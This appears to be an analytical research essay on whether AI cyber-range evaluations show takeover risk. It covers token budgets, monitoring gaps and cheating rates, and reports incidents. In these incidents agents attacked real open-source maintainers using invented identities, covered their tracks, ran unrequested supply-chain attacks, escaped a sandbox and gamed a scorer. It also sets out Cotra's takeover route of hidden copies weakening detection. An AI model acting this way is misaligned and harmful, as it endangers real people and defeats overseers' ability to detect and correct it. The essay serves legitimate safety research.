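| Withheld details of the network, its flaws and its passwords (Kimi K3) | 55.7 per cent of attempts succeed | 15.4 per cent | Overstates by 3.6 times |
| Turned on standard software defences (Mythos Preview) | 157 exploits | 45 exploits | Overstates by up to 3.5 times |
| Raised the network from about 7 machines to about 50 (Kimi K3) | 60.8 per cent | 50.2 per cent | Overstates by 1.2 times |
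| Raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million (leading models) | Time horizon of about 2 hours | About 14 hours | Understates by 7 times |
| Kept the model working longer, with better notes (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 32.4 per cent of milestones | 67.0 per cent | Understates by 2.1 times |

These ratios can't be compared directly, because a sevenfold longer time horizon is not the same as a sevenfold higher success rate. But they do suggest which faults to worry about. For example, hints matter far more than network size.

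### Faults that exaggerate the danger

Many of these faults come from capture-the-flag contests, in which players search a vulnerable computer for a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists what such contests leave out. The machines usually all run Linux, each can reach all the others, and there are few false trails. Designers also avoid making players do the slow work of exploring a network, because players find it boring, but Ghanem thinks it is probably one of the most important steps. Good monitoring is also rare, and he says a model's ability to avoid it is probably the first thing he would check.

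The table has no row for a live defence team because no study seems to have run the same model on the same network with and without one. The effect could be very large, since even a one-in-ten chance of catching each failed attempt would usually stop an intruder that makes many of them. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI came fairly close to testing this. It gave several models an ordinary researcher's access and let them attack a staging copy of its research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 of tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. The value of a defence team therefore depends heavily on which tools it has, and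 on whether anyone acts on the alerts, which AISI did not test.

Nobody knows how much planted routes inflate the results. Two models solved Zero Energy, which had no planted route, so planted routes can't explain all of the recent progress.

### Faults that hide it

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like a real intrusion. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Small budgets also understate the pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released in the year before AISI's study, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

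Larger token budgets are affordable for a single run. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so further gains become expensive. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, and another gain of the same size would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens.

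A larger token budget may also help less against defenders. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed for every 2.5 million tokens it uses, it has only a 36 per cent chance of using 50 million tokens unnoticed. A model that solves a range through long trial and error could therefore do much worse on a monitored network, and a test that varies only the budget doesn't measure how much worse.

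Elicitation is harder to measure. A model works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and stores its notes, and AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Kang and colleagues doubled one model's score by changing both its working method and its budget, so their result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Most tests also run one agent at a time. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident doesn't show how much worse a single agent would have done. A useful experiment would compare one agent with a group of twenty on the same networks, with the same total budget.

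A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox had worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite precautions. This shows that a model can recognise a test, but not that it would then underperform. The evidence from hacking tests mostly suggests that models try too hard to pass. A model with a reason to hide its abilities might behave differently, and ordinary scores would not reveal it.

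### When a model cheats

AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks the task's rules, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the lowest rate was 7.8 per cent of runs, for Claude Mythos Preview, and the highest was 14.1 per cent, for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not clearly cheat more. These rates are minimums, because an AI monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some.

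Asking the model is not a reliable way to detect cheating. Models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their chain of thought often did not mention the cheating. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing scores. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in its published results, though its review may have missed some cases.

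The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's score. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. A modest number of cheats can have this effect because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose the success rate drops by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles. If counting cheats as successes raises the rate by 20 points at every length, the estimated horizon doubles four times, making it 16 times as long.

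It isn't obvious that a cheat should count as a failure in a hacking test, because real intruders follow no rules. But some cheats show much more ability than others. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test in which Kimi K3 downloaded a benchmark's public files and read the answers, because the testers had left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable. The result is almost no evidence about hacking ability. In one of AISI's tests, which a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt failed, but it is much closer to what takeover scenarios describe. Testers could record cheats as a separate outcome and note what each one required, so that readers can decide how to count them for their own purposes.

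### Tests that don't last, and scores with nothing beside them

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a range designed to be twice as hard as the best model can manage at the time will be just within reach when it opens. To stay useful for another five months, it would have to be about four times as hard. Designers have to guess how hard such tasks will be because no model has attempted them yet, and AISI guessed wrong about Zero Energy.

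Once models pass a test every time, its score gives only a lower bound on their ability. Zero Energy can show that GPT-6.2 Astra is cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Astra, but it can no longer show whether the next model succeeds more often. Money alone would not produce harder ranges quickly because, as Ghanem points out, the people who can build a convincing company network are mostly busy defending real ones. Software can generate networks, but he thinks it struggles to make them coherent enough that a document on one machine reveals something useful about another.

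Human scores are even scarcer. Public contests provide them because hundreds of people attempt the same puzzles, but the answers then circulate online and may end up in a model's training data. Private ranges avoid this problem but lack the human comparison. AISI's figure of 20 human hours for The Last Ones, for instance, is only an estimate. The live university test by Lin, Jones and colleagues is a rare case in which AI agents and ten human professionals attacked the same real network.

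A model's 50 per cent success rate is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. If skilled human teams would succeed 90 per cent of the time under the same conditions, the model is a weaker version of a threat companies already face. If they would succeed 5 per cent of the time, the model can do something new, and past experience with human intruders is a poor guide. The second result would support the takeover scenario much more strongly than the first.

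A good comparison would need more than a handful of teams. Suppose five human teams attempted Zero Energy and three succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's record of 12 out of 12 would look far better, but if the humans and the model were equally good, both failures would still fall to the humans by chance about 7 per cent of the time. One 20-hour attempt costs $1,200 at $60 an hour, the professional rate in the university study. That is affordable for a single range, but much less so for an operation that takes an expert weeks.

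### AISI's agents on the open internet

Connecting a test to the real world is the easiest way to make it realistic, but it also lets the test harm people. In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an old one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

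In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. One agent also left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

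AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and none had escaped from its sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs they could have solved legitimately. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because general security monitoring picked up an unusual data transfer. Staff stopped the runs within an hour.

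The episode is difficult to interpret because the models may not have believed their target was real. An agent that thinks everything around it is simulated may attack a person it would otherwise leave alone, so a test can exaggerate how willing a model is to do harm. AISI later examined this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the task with an edited summary of events. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the attack rate did not fall when the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model often wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Other models attacked less often. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript,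 against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

Other testers have had similar accidents without meaning to connect anything. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it. Irregular invented a company for one of its scenarios without realising that the name matched a real web domain, and several models attacked that domain before anyone noticed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such events occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. They are hard to catch because the log of a hacking test is full of hacking, and ordinary monitoring software flags nearly all of it.

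Irregular still argues that controlled internet access is sometimes necessary, because real attackers use the internet and scenarios "lose fidelity" without it. AISI has been more cautious and paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume. By then AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen and changed how it designs tests. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI will run future evaluations without internet access. AISI's own August report was slightly less strict, saying that staff would have to justify any access rather than grant it by default.

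### What an offline test can't see

An agent tested offline can't look up security flaws published after its training ended. It also can't rent a server, open an account, download tools the testers didn't supply or persuade a stranger to help. Takeover scenarios rely on several of these actions, so offline scores probably understate what a model could do with an internet connection. They also provide less evidence of how it would behave online.

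Designers of an offline range can simulate the missing things they think of, such as a code-hosting site, employees, and a server-rental company with a bank. AISI has used simulations to study supply-chain attacks like the one in July, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models. But AISI built those simulations after an agent had tried such an attack in the real world. An offline range is much less likely to reveal a route that its designers never imagined.

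Stopping a run early also limits what testers can learn. WDEZ reports that Anthropic has a classifier that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting online, blocks the action before it runs, and ends the task. This is clearly the right policy on a connected machine, but testers then learn only that the model tried, not whether the attempt would have worked or what the model would have done when somebody objected. In AISI's incident, the agent tried to cover its tracks after a person had challenged it. Testers could learn some of this by letting such a run continue in a fully isolated copy of the range.

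### A better test

A more informative test would combine features that existing tests mostly have separately.

| Feature | What the testers would do | What it would correct |
|---|---|---|
| Live response team | Staff watch the networks for 12 weeks without knowing when attacks will come. Some weeks have none | Missing defenders, and alertness that no real company could sustain |
| Unfamiliar networks | Separate teams build 12 networks with different designs and no planted route | Planted routes, and repeated success on one network |
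| Two starting points | The attacker begins outside in one attempt at each network and inside in another | Uncertainty about whether AI can get its own foothold |
| Detection scored with success | Each result shows whether the attacker reached the objective, and when defenders noticed and removed it | Noise that costs nothing |
| Human attackers | Professional teams attack the same networks with the same access, time limit and defenders | Missing human scores |
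| Results registered in advance | Testers publish the budget, thresholds and treatment of cheating before the first attempt | Thresholds that move after the result |

Scoring detection together with success would change how some models compare. Suppose two models each reach the objective in 12 of 24 attempts, but defenders notice the first in 3 attempts and the second in 20. Both would get the same score under today's usual method, although only the first would be much use in a scenario that depends on hiding. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes the related point that two models can have similar pass rates even if one is more prone to disruptive actions. Testers should also publish the defenders' false alarms, so that readers can tell skilled defenders from those who disconnect indiscriminately.

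Running the AI would be a small part of the cost. Testing it on twelve networks with two starting points each makes 24 attempts, which would cost $120,000 at $5,000 of computing per attempt. Having three professionals work 80 hours on each of 24 matching attempts would cost about $346,000 at $60 an hour. Keeping four analysts on duty around the clock for 12 weeks would cost about $484,000 at the same rate. The total is roughly $950,000, excluding the cost of building the networks. If each network took as long to build as Zero Energy, all 12 would take one team 60 months, or five teams a year. These are rough guesses, and good responders may well charge more.

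Time would be a bigger problem than money. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before its release, while a 12-week exercise might end after the model's successor had come out. Developers therefore can't use the full exercise to decide whether to release a model, but evaluators could use it to calibrate the quick tests that inform that decision. If a model scored 90 per cent on an undefended range and 30 per cent in the full exercise, forecasters would have a first estimate of how far to discount the next undefended score, though the discount might change as models get better at avoiding detection.

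Even this design would leave a lot of uncertainty. Twelve successes in 24 attempts would be compatible with true success rates from about 29 to 71 per cent. Attempts on the same network are also not fully independent, and the defenders would learn from each one. They would know an exercise was under way even without knowing the dates. A model could still deliberately hold back. The exercise also would not measure whether the model could spread between networks or survive for many months.

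AISI has announced plans that cover parts of this design. It will test models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and check whether scores have stopped rising before it treats them as a limit. It is also working on ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, and will check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. The two starting points planned for the next version of Zero Energy would cover another part. AISI also plans to repeat the exercise on its own cloud platform as models improve. Adding a live response team to that exercise would take little extra work, because the network and the detection systems already exist. AISI would only have to keep the date from the people who read the alerts.

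## From successful intrusions to lasting control

An AI could pass every test proposed so far and still be a long way from taking over. A takeover story that depends on hacking makes five claims about the AI:

- It can break into many well-run networks.
- It would try to gain power without anyone asking it to.
- It can turn access into resources such as computing, money or machinery.
- It can keep those resources after people discover what it is doing.
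- It can use them to gain power that people cannot take back.

Hacking tests mainly measure break-ins, and the other claims need evidence of other kinds.

| Claim | What hacking tests contribute | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Most of the evidence | Trials at defended companies |
| Trying | A little, when a model attacks something nobody asked it to | Behaviour in ordinary work, and after a task is over |
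| Gaining resources | Some, such as whether a copy runs on a stolen GPU | How much an AI could take, and how much a takeover needs |
| Keeping them | Little, since most ranges have no defenders | Clean-ups by owners who know about the intruder |
| Lasting power | Almost nothing | How well governments and utilities manage without the affected systems |

Suppose someone gives each of the five claims a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. If tests then prove beyond doubt that AI can break in, the total rises only to 0.7^4, or 24 per cent. The real gain could be larger, because some of the skills that get an AI into a network also help it to stay there. A sceptic could also make any scenario look unlikely by splitting it into more steps. Fifteen steps at 70 per cent each would give a total of about half of 1 per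 cent.

### Whether an AI would try

The testers told the models to attack in Zero Energy, so their success there is no evidence that they would attack unprompted. AISI tested that in a separate simulation and published the results on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity.

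Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

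The 29.2 per cent mixes a tendency with a capability, because a model has to start an unrequested attack and then succeed at it:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

The score alone doesn't show how much of a result comes from a model's tendency to attack and how much from its skill. A model that tries in 30 per cent of runs and always succeeds gets the same score as one that always tries and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If Sol had tried in 30 per cent of runs and succeeded in about a fifth of those attempts, it would have scored about 6 per cent, and its whole gap from Astra could be due to skill. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so Astra probably has a stronger tendency to attack as well.

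The 29.2 per cent figure also doesn't measure how likely Astra is to attack somebody in normal use. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. A model's tendencies also depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol, and a safety overview from OpenAI reports that Astra takes fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. These are the developer's own tests, but they needn't conflict with AISI's, because a model could become more careful in office work while becoming more likely to overstep in a hacking exercise.

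Takeover scenarios that depend on hacking require an AI that is both able to break into systems and inclined to do so unasked. A model that constantly tries but can't get past a login page is a nuisance. The scenarios also don't describe a model that could break into any company but never does so unasked, though such a model may be dangerous if people misuse it.

Unrequested attacks also happen outside simulations. Help Net Security reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened files that were not public. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog describes another case, in which OpenAI gave a model a harmless machine-learning task and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted publicly on GitHub.

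In the GitHub case and the Hugging Face break-in, the agents broke rules to do better at their tasks. Takeover scenarios usually depend on an AI that keeps seeking power after its task ends, and hardly any tests measure this. Testers could let an agent acquire credentials during a task, tell it that the task is finished and scored, and leave it running. If it kept the credentials, hid them or used them to get more, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive for power than another unrequested attack during a task.

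### What stolen access is worth

Criminals already turn access into money, so it's reasonable to assume that a capable AI could too. It's harder to say how much it would need. Suppose eight GPUs can run 50 AI agents at once, a figure chosen only for illustration. The 2,000 GPUs that Sable obtains would then run 12,500 agents, about as many workers as a large company has. Karnofsky estimated that an AI using its own developer's computers could run several hundred million copies. If the number were 300 million, that would be 24,000 times as many as Sable could run.

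So an AI that wants a large workforce has good reason to stay with its developer and misuse the hardware it already runs on. It would still need to do some hacking, mainly to get around the developer's monitoring. But breaking into thousands of other organizations' networks would gain it relatively little computing power and give thousands of security teams a chance to notice it.

### The claim that July was more than halfway to takeover

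Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, thinks the danger starts inside the developer. In a post published in the same week as the investigators' report, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her informal judgement of how far AI behaviour had moved towards takeover in six months, not a probability. Six months earlier, a single agent might cheat by editing a test so that it passed. She considered how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how much they deceived.

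Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had assumed that the agents were after the answers to their test, but Platformer quotes Cotra's finding that they had already worked out how to derive them. Some agents accepted failing their own task so that the group could learn something. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

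Cotra describes a route from there to takeover. Agents set up a hidden group of copies inside the AI company and weaken the systems that should detect them. The company keeps supplying computing power and training better models, which the hidden group recruits. As the company hands over more of its work to AI, the group comes to control how the company develops new models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models, which would let the AIs seize power directly.

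In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) is particularly worried by the cooperation. He argues that AI systems may coordinate both better and much faster than people. If he is right, a human response that needs several companies and governments to agree could be too slow, even if each has good security staff.

Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting group of copies within about six months, which means by the end of February 2027. This forecast covers only the first step in her account of takeover. A developer could test it by building a replica of its research network, instructing agents to hide copies there, and seeing whether its security team finds them all. If the agents succeeded, that would show they could take this step, but not that they would do so uninstructed or that the later steps in her account would follow.

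#### Replies

Redwood Research took a middle position while the facts were still coming out. Its post interprets the behaviour as "score-seeking", meaning the models try to get a high score from whatever is grading them, regardless of instructions or side effects. Redwood considers this less frightening than a model with a secret long-term plan. A score-seeker has less reason to sabotage future safety work. It also has little reason to avoid discovery afterwards, so it will probably cause more incidents that serve as warnings. But Redwood still sees a direct risk of takeover if such models become more capable, because the surest way to get a high score might eventually be to remove the people who could lower it.

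The investigators' findings weaken the reassuring half of this argument. Redwood had hoped that a score-seeking model set to monitor another would report it, since the monitor would be looking after its own score, but warned that models might collude if training had taught them to cooperate. Agents that sacrifice their own score for the group behave more as that warning describes. This doesn't prove that a monitor would cover for them, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to report them without testing it.

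The reader who described the GitHub case accepted that score-seeking was plausible but objected to inferring takeover from it. The incident showed extreme pursuit of one goal in one hacking test, and the reader argued that it did not demonstrate "a durable drive for power". This missing evidence is the most important gap in Cotra's case. Her scale measures how the agents behaved while they had a test to pass, so a swarm that disbands after the test could score highly on cooperation and deception without being any closer to seeking control.

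Other critics blame the company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) similarly criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for describing an AI civilisation and a conspiracy. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes the attack as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that should be expected in complex, tightly connected systems.

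Their criticism is a good reason not to assume that agents would get as far in a better-run company. But poor sandboxing explains only how the agents could attack Hugging Face, not why they did. The criticism also offers limited comfort if other developers are as careless, because a takeover that would fail against a careful company could still succeed against a badly run one. Saxe, who ran such tests at Meta, describes a culture of sixty-hour weeks and pressure to release models, and says safety staff can find it hard to get protections adopted.

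### The case for recovery

Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher who says he isn't a computer security specialist, argues that severe attacks would provoke a strong response. Technology companies together worth more than $10 trillion would lose much of their value if AI made ordinary security useless, so they have a strong incentive to pay for better protection. Rich defenders could also outspend attackers. A software maker that spends $100 million on an AI search for flaws should find most of what an attacker would find for $10 million. Many organisations have also neglected easy security improvements because attacks haven't yet cost them enough.

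For these reasons, Gooen doubts that people using AI to hack will cause more than $1 trillion of damage a year for over five years before AI transforms the economy. In ChinaTalk, Saxe cites estimates that all cybercrime already costs between $500 billion and $1 trillion a year, and guesses that it grows by about 10 per cent annually. At that rate, $500 billion becomes $1 trillion in a little over seven years without any dramatic new kind of attack. Total losses of $1 trillion would therefore be weak evidence about takeover, and they wouldn't refute Gooen, because he means only the damage that AI adds.

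The response to recent attacks gives his argument some early support. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share defensive tools, although Platformer regards it as mostly a lobbying effort. When a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in November 2026, the prime minister ordered a rapid assessment of defences across the government, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. But organisations can announce measures like these much faster than they can repair their systems, and the median time to patch a flaw was rising before the attacks of 2026.

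Gooen's mechanism also depends on people noticing the damage. It should work well against a conspicuous campaign across thousands of companies, but badly against an AI that hides inside its developer and causes no losses until it is ready. He accepts something close to this. He doubts that human hackers will cause a catastrophe, but he thinks hacking could be a critical tool for a powerful, hostile AI. He wants people to discuss narrow dangers, such as an AI copying itself out of a company, separately from cybercrime in general.

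Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They allow that its effects could be enormous, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They have since described their view as a claim that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a technology, not when they develop it. An AI that is very good at hacking gains power over a bank or a power station only if it gets access, and people usually decide how much access it has. When they do, they can limit that access, require a human signature or keep an older system in reserve.

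The July intrusion is a problem for this view because the harm arose while OpenAI was internally testing models, at least one of which it had not yet released. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running a thousand agents on a badly isolated network is a kind of deployment, and that OpenAI could have decided to isolate it better. That seems fair, but it means that a developer's internal use of AI needs the same controls as public use. The two sides then disagree about whether people will keep making such decisions or hand them over to AI because it is faster and cheaper.

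Saxe begins by noting that people in national security have warned since the early 2000s of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a hack with the strategic effect of a surprise military attack. It never came, and Saxe thinks this is partly because computer-controlled machinery can often be operated manually. He also wonders why anyone expected hacking to match the effect of bombs.

Saxe is less sure about the future. One person can now direct many hacking agents, so an attack that once hit a single target could hit a hundred at once, perhaps alongside a conventional invasion. He gives "substantial probability" to a future in which hacking has strategic effects. But he believes AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far, because software makers can search their code for flaws before releasing it and thousands of AI monitors could watch networks that a few dozen people watch today. He thinks defenders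 would win if everyone adopted these tools well, and sees slow adoption as the problem.

Even if Saxe's hundredfold attack succeeded, it would not be a takeover. A government at war may need only a few hours of confusion, because its army can take advantage of that time, but an AI without an army or a population behind it has to make its gains last.

### Observations that would separate the two sides

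Both sides expect AI to get better at hacking, so another benchmark record has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Both can also expect more attacks. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that AI lets people without skill do damage that used to require experts, which would increase crime even if no AI acted for itself. Britain's NCSC expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack would be weak evidence about takeover, and what happens after the break-in would be more informative.

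#### Stolen computing that an AI holds for months after discovery

People who find the takeover story plausible expect a capable AI to hide spare copies or disable the systems that look for them. On the ordinary-technology view, owners who know that an intruder is using their machines can always cut the power. An AI's survival would support the takeover story only if the owners knew about the AI and were making a serious effort to remove it. Old computer worms can survive for years on machines that nobody cleans, so survival on neglected machines is not evidence that an AI could take over.

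The nearest precedent is OpenAI's failed clean-up of its own network in early July. WeLiveSecurity reports that agents OpenAI started afterwards used notes left by earlier ones. Only information survived the clean-up, though, and no AI kept control of computing that OpenAI was trying to take back.

A higher score on a range such as Zero Energy can't show this difference, because the test ends with the break-in. Showing it would require a test that continues afterwards, while the owners try to regain control of their machines.

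#### Recovery that fails despite full effort

An organisation makes a full effort to recover if it disconnects whatever it must, rebuilds its systems from clean copies, replaces every credential and brings in outside experts. The takeover scenario predicts that a sufficiently capable AI would sometimes regain access despite this effort, whereas the rival view predicts slow and expensive recoveries that eventually work.

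The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, was slow to restore its services after a recent cyberattack. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that the department detected the attack on a Thursday night and took services offline as a precaution, and that several were still down on Saturday. DWP later restored the online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people receive, and brought other services back in phases, explaining that returning too quickly could create a bigger risk. Regular pension and benefit payments continued throughout.

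The prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled this attack, but investigators had not finished their work. Engadget mentioned the worry that rogue AI might be behind several recent hacks, including this one, but gave no evidence. The case is therefore at most a precedent for recovery from an AI-assisted attack. It also shows why a weeks-long outage shouldn't count as a failed recovery, because part of the delay was deliberate.

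*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, describes four two-hour exercises that explored what a failed recovery might look like. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They faced a massive cyberattack and later learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, and they wanted secure communications, backup systems and a plan prepared in advance. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so uncertainty about the culprit could delay a recovery.

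The exercises are useful evidence of how prepared officials feel, but they can't show that an AI could cause such a crisis, because the organisers wrote the spread into the scenario.

Benchmarks omit recovery almost entirely. Testers reset a cyber range after each run, and no one depends on it for services such as pension payments. A higher score implies that more organisations will have to recover from an attack, which both sides expect, but it doesn't indicate how many will fail to recover.

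#### Physical control that outlasts manual override

In a manual override, staff disconnect the computers and operate the equipment by hand. Saxe's example is a Russian attack on part of Ukraine's power grid, apparently the December 2015 attack. As he recalls, a couple of hundred thousand people lost electricity for about four hours, until the operators switched to manual control. He considers Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, perhaps the greatest strategic success of any hack. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges, but the attackers did not end up running the plant.

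The Korea Times reports a smaller case from 2026, in which British meat suppliers' fridges heated up overnight after hacks on software that supermarkets across Europe use. An attack on one shared product can have physical effects in many places, but spoiling meat doesn't give an attacker the control that a takeover needs.

Attacking many sites at once would strain the crews who override the hacked systems. If a crew needs four hours to restore a site and every site has its own crew, a hundred simultaneous outages would still end within four hours. With only ten crews, the last site would get its power back after 40 hours. That could be disastrous for hospitals, but it would still be temporary. To make the outages last, the AI would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, stop the crews from working, or attack systems that nobody can run by hand.

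Systems that nobody can run by hand may become more common. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, doubted that much of modern warfare has a backup like the one in Ukraine, since armies no longer keep Cold War radios in reserve. Cotra's account likewise ends with governments that depend on AI. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, people can avoid this by keeping the alternatives working, but that would fail if people let the alternatives decay to save money.

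AI models have already completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. Even a perfect score there would show only that a model can reach the controls, which Russian hackers did in Ukraine without AI. The simulation has no engineers who could operate the equipment by hand, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could keep control. Utilities could gather evidence on this without testing any AI, by disconnecting a plant's computers in a drill and timing how long the staff can keep it running.
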